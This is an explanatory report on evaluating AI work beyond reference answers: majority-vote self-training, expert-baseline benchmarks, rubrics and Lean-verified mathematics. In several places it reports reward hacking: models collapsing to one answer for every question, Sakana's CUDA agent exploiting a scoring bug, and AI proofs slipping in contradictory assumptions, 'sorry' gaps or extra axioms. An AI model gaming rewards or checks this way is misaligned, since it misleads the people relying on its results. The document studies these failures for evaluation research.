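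Part of the improvement may have come from clearer answers rather than better mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% on medium ones, so difficulty cannot explain all its failures. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it got 71.2% right with answers averaging 624 tokens. The untrained model may often have reached the token limit before finishing or failed to present its answer properly.

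Zuo and colleagues also explain why training worked on AIME even though the majority answer was initially right only 37% of the time. Wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and correctly got a reward of 0. As a result, 92% of the rewards were right.

But this percentage can be misleading. Suppose that ten of 64 answers give the same wrong number, four give the right one, and the other 50 are all different and wrong. Those 50 correctly receive a reward of zero, so 78% of the rewards are right. Yet training reinforces only the wrong number and makes the right answer less likely. The improvement must come from questions where the most common answer is right, or from learning that carries over between questions.

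### Why the reward can rise as accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*) used majority votes in longer training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 mathematics problems (the DAPO dataset) and tested it on three competitions with known answers. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward suddenly jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text, followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

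That behavior maximizes the reward, which depends only on agreement among the model's answers. If the model gives the same answer to every question, every answer matches the majority and gets the full reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that had trained on science questions for 846 steps with majority-vote rewards. In its reasoning, the model correctly calculated a mass of 68.4 grams for one question and derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed for another. It gave "0" as the final answer to both and received a reward of 1.0 each time.

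Majority votes can also do harm without such a complete collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how one full update changes the probability p of the majority answer:

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β limits how far the model can move. Suppose e^(1/β) = 2, and a wrong answer starts with a probability of 30% and the right one with 20%:

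| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 46% | 15% |
| 2 | 63% | 11% |
| 3 | 77% | 6% |

If the right answer had started at 30%, its probability would have risen to 77% instead. The reward would have risen in exactly the same way, so we cannot use it to tell the two cases apart.

A proof by He and colleagues shows that if the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. If the majority answer never changed on any question, training could not raise accuracy above that of the original model's majority vote. But in one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's average accuracy exceeded the original majority-vote accuracy by more than 20 points, so the majority answer must have changed on some questions.

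Learning from other questions probably explains this. He et al. trained a model on single problems, using a reward based on its confidence. In 22 of 25 cases, training did not change whether its preferred answer to that problem was right. They then trained it on each of six problems where the most highly rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training apparently strengthened general habits that helped with those other problems.

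### Longer runs and independent checks

He and colleagues also ran the most thorough of these tests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems and measured its accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts at each question. Training on majority votes initially matched or beat training on the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

They tuned the settings of this method and four others that reward a model's confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, but in different ways:

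- **Majority votes** and one of the confidence measures declined most slowly.
- **Rewarding the probability of the whole answer** led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers the total probability.
- **Rewarding low uncertainty per word** led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

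With a small dataset, a model is less likely to learn to give every question the same answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on AIME 2024 questions. Agreement among its answers quickly reached its limit, and accuracy against the true answers leveled off at around step 125. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only 30 questions, a model can settle on a separate answer to each. Once all its answers to a question agree, every advantage is zero and training on that question no longer changes the model. With thousands of new questions, it is easier to reach agreement by giving them all the same answer.

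Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies for larger datasets:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used the true answers to find the best stopping point. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted once on every question, and training used those labels throughout. This was much more stable and worked about as well as updating the votes.
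- **Easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data, with results comparable to training on the full set with true answers. The researchers could pick these questions by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without an answer key.

Stopping early requires some ground truth, because the reward alone would favor a collapsed model. Fixing the labels and selecting questions by agreement don't require any, but fixed labels preserve the original model's mistakes, and selecting by agreement favors questions the model can probably already answer.

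Most newer methods keep the majority vote and try to control it. *SelectTTRL* (2026) changes only which questions the model trains on. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how large the majority is and how often the majority answer changes, so that training can be adjusted before a wrong answer takes over. Both can be measured without an answer key, but a stable majority for a wrong answer can look the same as one for a right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

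Checks from outside the model can break that tie, because their results do not change when the model becomes more confident. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. He et al. found preliminary evidence that rewards based on external checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof, can avoid the collapse.

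## Professional work: comparing AI output with an expert's

A legal memo, a floor plan or an advertising video has no answer key, and no program can score it as it would a game of Go. Evaluators can still pay a professional to do the same job as the AI and ask other people which version is better. The professional's version then serves as a baseline that the AI's version can surpass.

### Counting wins and ties

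In a blind pairwise comparison, a grader looks at a task and two pieces of work without knowing who produced which, then picks the better one or calls a tie. Evaluators repeat this over many tasks and reduce the wins, ties and losses to one number. Take four imaginary systems, each compared with an expert on 100 tasks:

| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins only | Wins or ties | Ties count as half |
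|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10% | 60% | 35% |

System A always ties with the expert and system B always wins, but both have a win-or-tie rate of 100%. Systems C and D also have the same rate, although C wins six times as often as D.

When some tasks end in ties, a win-or-tie rate of 50% is below parity with the expert. If two equally good experts tie on 20% of tasks, each wins 40% and loses 40%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

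Evaluators also need to randomize which version the grader sees first. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which three experts judged 250 pairs. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program could have matched the experts that often by always choosing the first item. Words in the file names revealed the preferred item almost as often.

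### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on work they had done. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average and often comes with files such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings.

The published results cover 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the expert's finished product. This gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

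In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate against experts, at 47.6%. Among OpenAI's own models, win rates ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as approaching parity with experts. Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it was still behind the experts even with ties counted as wins.

AI output that loses to an expert's can still be usable. When other experts re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they called its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings and better than the expert's in another 23%. In the remaining half or so, they described it as usable but weaker than the expert's.

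### Graders' errors and preferences

The 23% would be a poor correction to GPT-5's score, because the experts re-examined only its losses, and its wins probably include some mistakes in its favor.

These mistakes can still limit how high a score gets. Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. Suppose that there are no ties and that every grader independently picks the better version with probability g. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

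g² + (1 − g)² = 0.71

which gives g ≈ 0.82. If a model's work is better on a share t of the tasks, its expected win rate is

gt + (1 − g)(1 − t)

The formula is the same as for a noisy answer key, with the grader in place of the key. A model that did better work on every task would win only 82% of comparisons.

Real graders find some pairs easier than others, so a model with an obvious advantage should exceed 82%. A less visible advantage is harder to get credit for. For example, a grader who has never encountered a particular legal risk may see a memo's paragraph about it as padding. Adding graders from the same occupation helps only if they don't all have the same gap in their knowledge.

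Appearance is much easier to judge. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the higher overall score, did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting problems, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about layout, so graders were right to consider it, but we can't tell from a win rate whether a model is ahead because of its formatting or its calculations.

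The comparisons were also not completely blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognized an AI's style could have favored or penalized it.

### When a system wins almost every time

Patwardhan and colleagues list having no upper limit as an advantage of win rates. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, but they point out that evaluators could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

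They would need to do this long before a system reached 100%. Under the Elo rating formula, a 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of 382 points, 99% to 798 and 99.9% to 1,200. In 1,980 comparisons, a system would lose about 20 at a 99% win rate and about two at 99.9%, and a few careless graders could produce that difference. A win also counts the same whether the system's memo was slightly clearer than the expert's or saved the client from a lawsuit.

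Using a stronger model as the baseline makes wins and losses more balanced, so the comparison is informative again. But the result then measures the new system's lead over another model. To estimate its lead over people, evaluators have to add this to the model's own lead over people, which assumes that a system that beats the model will also beat everyone the model beats. The program that defeated KataGo but lost to amateurs is a counterexample.

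### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, video and game development. They took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

Unlike in GDPval, evaluators know which version is the professional's. They give the AI's version one of three grades:

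1. It is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It is as good as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better overall than the professional's.

The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that a majority of three evaluators graded 2 or 3. The evaluators record whether the AI did better than the professional, but the automation rate omits this because it counts both grades the same way.

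A separate Elo rating is meant to preserve differences in quality between acceptable versions of a project. Evaluators compare two AI systems' versions, and if both are acceptable, the better one wins. Mazeika and colleagues set the human baseline at 1,000, which AI systems can exceed. The best system had a rating of 509 in October 2025.

The automation rate has risen quickly:

| Results published | Best system | Automation rate |
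|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise, because by the time of the Fable 5 test, the evaluators were also giving agents up to 24 hours per project and having a second agent criticize the work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out.

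Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% means it matched or beat the professional on about 99 of the 240 projects. We can't tell from this rate how many of those it did better on.

### How reliable the acceptance decisions are

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was acceptable. That is well above GDPval's 71%, but it is weak evidence that evaluators would agree about good work, because nearly all the work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). If they each accepted a random 41.3%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would now be much stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

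Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision, which is little time to find a hidden flaw or strength in a project that took days. The researchers rechecked every AI deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, but they describe no such check of the rejected ones. Rechecking only accepted work removes undeserved successes but not undeserved failures, which makes the automation rate a cautious estimate.

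Automating the decision introduced a larger error in the other direction. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and compared both versions. It set the judge's passing threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier systems was about the same as the human evaluators', 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
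| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, but it accepted two to three times as much work as people did. Its threshold had worked for obviously bad deliverables but was too lenient for ones that looked good. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating professional software.

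### Rubrics

Some evaluators use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, instead of asking which version is better overall. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a prominent example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote the rubrics for grading a model's replies.

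A rubric is more flexible than a reference answer because a reply can satisfy a criterion in any wording. However, a rubric only gives credit for what its writers thought of. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for recommending emergency care, three for asking when the pain started and two for advising the person not to drive. Two replies that do all of this both get 10 out of 10, even if one also points out that a medicine mentioned earlier makes a common first-aid measure dangerous.

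The maximum score is therefore a ceiling, although it can be higher than the score the experts' own work would earn. A physician may list ten things that a good reply should contain but remember only seven when answering a patient. A model that includes all ten would outscore the physician. This would be an improvement, but the model would be applying physicians' knowledge more thoroughly, not going beyond it.

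An average rubric score can also hide serious lapses. The best models doubled their HealthBench scores within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that their worst-case performance was a third lower and that they remained unreliable in emergencies.

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for freelance projects and gave them up for a different reason. A design could technically meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. So a rubric can overrate mediocre work as well as underrate excellent work. An overall comparison avoids a fixed list of criteria, but it depends more on the grader's ability to recognize quality.

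### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI graded models on the kind of work its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, the highest of the six (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Scores are percentages on a rubric that reflects what Epoch expects of human work.

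*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Hand grading produced this 17-point difference even though the two models are roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Hong and colleagues give some reasons why results on benchmarks and real work can differ. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would. But there are few of them, and they all come from one organization, so another employer might find a smaller gap or a different leader.

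None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. If Epoch had used the contractor as its only baseline for that task, it would have reported that AI had caught up with people.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so if Epoch had used them as graders, they could have marked some of these failures as successes.

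Hong found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A grader has to know the subject to notice these weaknesses, because they may not be obvious in a well-written, complete report.

### Setting the expert's score to 1

When a program can measure quality on a continuous scale, evaluators can also report how far a system is ahead of an expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI research. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being evaluated designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

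Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They also created a deliberately weak solution to each task. If y is a system's test score, its normalized score is

(y − weak solution's score) / (best expert's score − weak solution's score)

This score has the same form as the "performance gap recovered" metric in weak-to-strong training. The weak solution gets 0, the best expert gets 1, and a system that beats the expert gets more than 1.

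The choice of expert makes a large difference. Suppose the weak solution scores 40, a model scores 70, and three experts score 50, 60 and 80:

| Expert used as the baseline | Model's normalized score |
|---|---|
| Weakest (50) | 3.0 |
| Middle (60) | 1.5 |
| Best (80) | 0.75 |

By this measure, the same model is three times as good as one expert and worse than another. Comparing it with the best human attempt at each task is a demanding standard, but calling that attempt "the best of 24 experts" would be misleading, because 24 experts across eight tasks average only three per task. More attempts at each task could only raise the best human score or leave it unchanged.

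### How far beyond the expert

Jaffe and Sherburn's main result is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes all 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

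This calculation doesn't count anything the model achieves after passing the expert. Suppose two models reach the expert's final score after 20 hours. One finishes with a normalized score of 1.5 and the other with 3. Both have a multiplier of 2, because the expert never reached a higher score at which to compare them.

To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then multiply the result by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the expert. For example, if a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.4 times as efficient as the expert, the new model scores 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. This is the same idea as replacing GDPval's human baseline with a stronger model.

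Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, but their normalized final score in the same experiments has doubled only about every 15 months. Saying that AI is "twice as good" as an expert is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies twice the efficiency or twice the improvement over a weak solution.

An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The model might have been further ahead if both had been given equal budgets rather than equal computing time.

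A program calculates the final score, so nobody has to judge whether the research is good. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, by contrast, tests whether a model prefers the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preferences 77% of the time. The researchers' preferences are the target, so a model with better judgment than theirs could lose points by disagreeing with them.

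TasteVal can avoid relying on such preferences only because its tasks have clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress in four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts who set the baseline could see their scores. The result still suggests that a model's lead over experts may shrink on work where it must decide for itself what counts as success.

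Beating the experts did not require new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a major component missing from the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. Of these, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component.

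## Mathematics and algorithms: results that no reference contains

An open problem in mathematics has no answer key or expert solution to use as a baseline, because nobody has solved it. Evaluators can still test a proposed solution with a verifier. A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, and a scoring program measures a property of the result, such as the size of a construction or the amount of computation an algorithm requires. Neither compares the result with an earlier solution, so both can evaluate results that surpass any existing reference.

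### Checking every step of a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write them as a = 2k and b = 2m. Then a + b = 2(k + m), which is even. If someone writes 2(k − m) by mistake, the proof checker Lean rejects the step. Lean accepts any valid proof, so a model gets full credit even for one unlike anything a person has written.

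### AlphaEvolve and scoring by program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to search for better programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem and supplies a simple first program. The user also provides an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the search:

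1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. A language model changes their code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the best correct ones to its collection and starts again.

One of AlphaEvolve's early results was on the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the answer is six. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

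AlphaEvolve's result is easy to check. Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if the directions to their centers are at least 60 degrees apart. AlphaEvolve produced 593 points, one for each direction. The directions are far enough apart if every two points are at least as far from each other as the farthest point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by two points and the origin, the side between the points is then the longest, so the opposite angle is the largest and must be at least 60 degrees. A computer can quickly check all 175,528 pairs, and the check has no rounding error because the coordinates are whole numbers.

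The old record of 592 was only a baseline. The check doesn't show whether 594 spheres would fit. A scoring program can establish that one construction is larger than another, but ruling out a larger one takes a proof.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

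The figures below combine counts from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, and from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 372 |
| – fully solved | About 234 |
| – solved in special cases | About 100 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Papers with some Lean code | About 325 (45%) |
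| Papers withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Other papers repaired by October 10 | 14 |

A complete Lean proof is just as valid after 4,000 failed attempts, whereas a test score can be high because someone picked the luckiest of many tries.

For papers without such a proof, it does matter. Suppose a model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,650. If nobody can tell the wrong proofs from the correct ones, the model will appear to have solved about 387 problems, and nearly one in ten of those solutions will be wrong.

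Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but none of the three papers had Lean code.

Three of the roughly 400 unformalized papers were withdrawn, but this rate of under 1% is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the papers. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

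Errors can also spread from one paper to another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the final proof would have only an 86% chance of being sound.

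### Multiplying faster than n log n

One of the October papers contradicts what experts believed about the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*.

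Later methods use the fast Fourier transform (FFT). An example in vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) multiplies 1234 by 5678. The school method's digit products add up, column by column, to

5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32

and carrying the tens from right to left gives 7,006,652. The FFT converts each number's digits into a new list of values. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and converting back gives the same column totals. For long numbers this takes far fewer steps than multiplying every pair of digits.

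In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven brought the cost down to about n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that this was widely believed to be the best possible rate. OpenAI's algorithm takes on the order of

n (log n)^(1 − ε)

steps, where ε is a small positive constant.

The improvement is tiny. With an illustrative ε of 0.001, the formula gives a saving of about 0.3% for numbers a billion bits long. To halve the work, log n would have to reach 2^1000, which has 302 digits. These figures leave out the constant factors, which are so large that the algorithm has no practical use.

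Suppose a test in September 2026 had asked for the fastest possible rate, with "n log n" as the gold answer. A judge using that answer would have marked the new algorithm's rate wrong. Removing the gold answer or polling several models would probably not have helped, since models trained on mathematicians' writing would have reflected the same belief. If the question had asked for the best *known* rate, the gold answer would have become wrong on October 6.

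Harvey called the new bound "utterly ridiculous", then worked through the argument. He concluded that it was plausible, though he had not checked most of the details. He could change his mind because he assessed the argument rather than comparing its conclusion with what he already believed.

Only a proof can establish the new algorithm's advantage, because it appears only at sizes that no one can test. A scoring program that timed both algorithms on numbers that fit in a computer would have scored the new one lower.

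A proof can also establish a limit that, unlike a reference, no system can surpass. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform of N values can be computed in about N√(log N) operations in the standard theoretical model, and that no method in that model can do essentially better. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof.

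### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a mistake in it. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The formal version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

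This mistake would do little damage, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. An extreme case is a theorem with contradictory assumptions, such as that a number x is both greater than 5 and less than 5. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. Rute (2025), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, mentions inconsistent assumptions as a simple way for an AI to make a proof look believable.

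How hard it is to check a statement depends mostly on its definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains many definitions that human experts have checked. Statements about newer or more complicated objects need additional ones:

| Statement | Code to read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 9 lines, using Mathlib's definition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of key definitions |
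| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |

The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification, but the definitions come from an AI-generated library, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume the code covers the whole paper.

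Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. They expect doing it badly to cause lasting damage.

### Incomplete proofs and exploited scores

Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unproved step. The code still runs, with a warning, so whoever checks it has to look for such gaps. Baksys, Dos Santos and Rute (2025), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, discussed a set of published AI proofs, at least one of which relied on such a gap. A stricter checking program marked that proof as incomplete, and Baksys suspected that the original researchers' program had accepted it.

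An AI can also add an axiom that assumes what it is supposed to prove. Rute accepts that an axiom may sometimes stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Running the check can itself be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and when Xena's author tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

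The checker can contain errors too, and Lean's developers described one in August 2026. A second, separately written checker provides some protection. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes using two checkers on OpenAI's November proof about how many operations matrix multiplication requires.

Scoring programs are usually easier to fool, because each new problem needs a new one. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that one of the most impressive examples was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program, which let some programs avoid the check for correct output.

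A scoring program can also be too lenient without containing a bug. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks it at 100 points. A search that rewards high scores may find a function that is positive at all 100 points but negative somewhere between them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the unstated constraints that would lead it to valid solutions.

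### Importance and understanding

Verifiers don't measure whether a result matters. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication also proved a new lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a question open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The proof assistant Lean had checked the central argument, but only for correctness.

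Evaluators therefore still ask people to judge importance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* presents a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A program checks each proposed solution, so the benchmark avoids the faulty answer keys of the original FrontierMath. This limits it to problems with solutions that a program can check, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the significance ratings rely on mathematicians' opinions.

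In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as AI benchmarks at all. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. They fear that producing solutions ever faster will leave no time for this work.

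The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, illustrates their concern. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

The obvious reply is that a theorem is true, and people can use it right away, whether or not anyone understands its proof. For example, OpenAI's theorem about the zeta function removes an unproved assumption from many other results, according to Leech and colleagues. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways.

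In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they do human ones.

These replies answer the worry that unread proofs are worthless, but they do not address the medalists' point about measurement. When only people solved problems, they needed new insights, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to track understanding. An AI can now solve a problem without anyone understanding more.

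### Scoring ideas by their similarity to later papers

A research idea is harder to verify than a proof, because no program can check whether it will succeed. Some benchmarks therefore return to references, using papers that scientists published later.

*HindSight* (2026) describes one such design:

1. A language model proposes ideas using only papers published before June 2023.
2. A program converts each idea, and the title and abstract of each paper from the following 30 months, into embeddings.
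3. It finds the papers most similar to the idea and keeps those above a fixed similarity threshold.

The idea's score then depends on the impact of the matching papers, such as their citations. Four imaginary ideas show what this does to originality:

| Idea | Similar papers within 30 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small variation on a popular method | 12, many of them highly cited | High score |
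| A good idea that nobody else had | None | No match |
| A good idea that others had four years later | None | No match |
| An idea that cannot work | None | No match |

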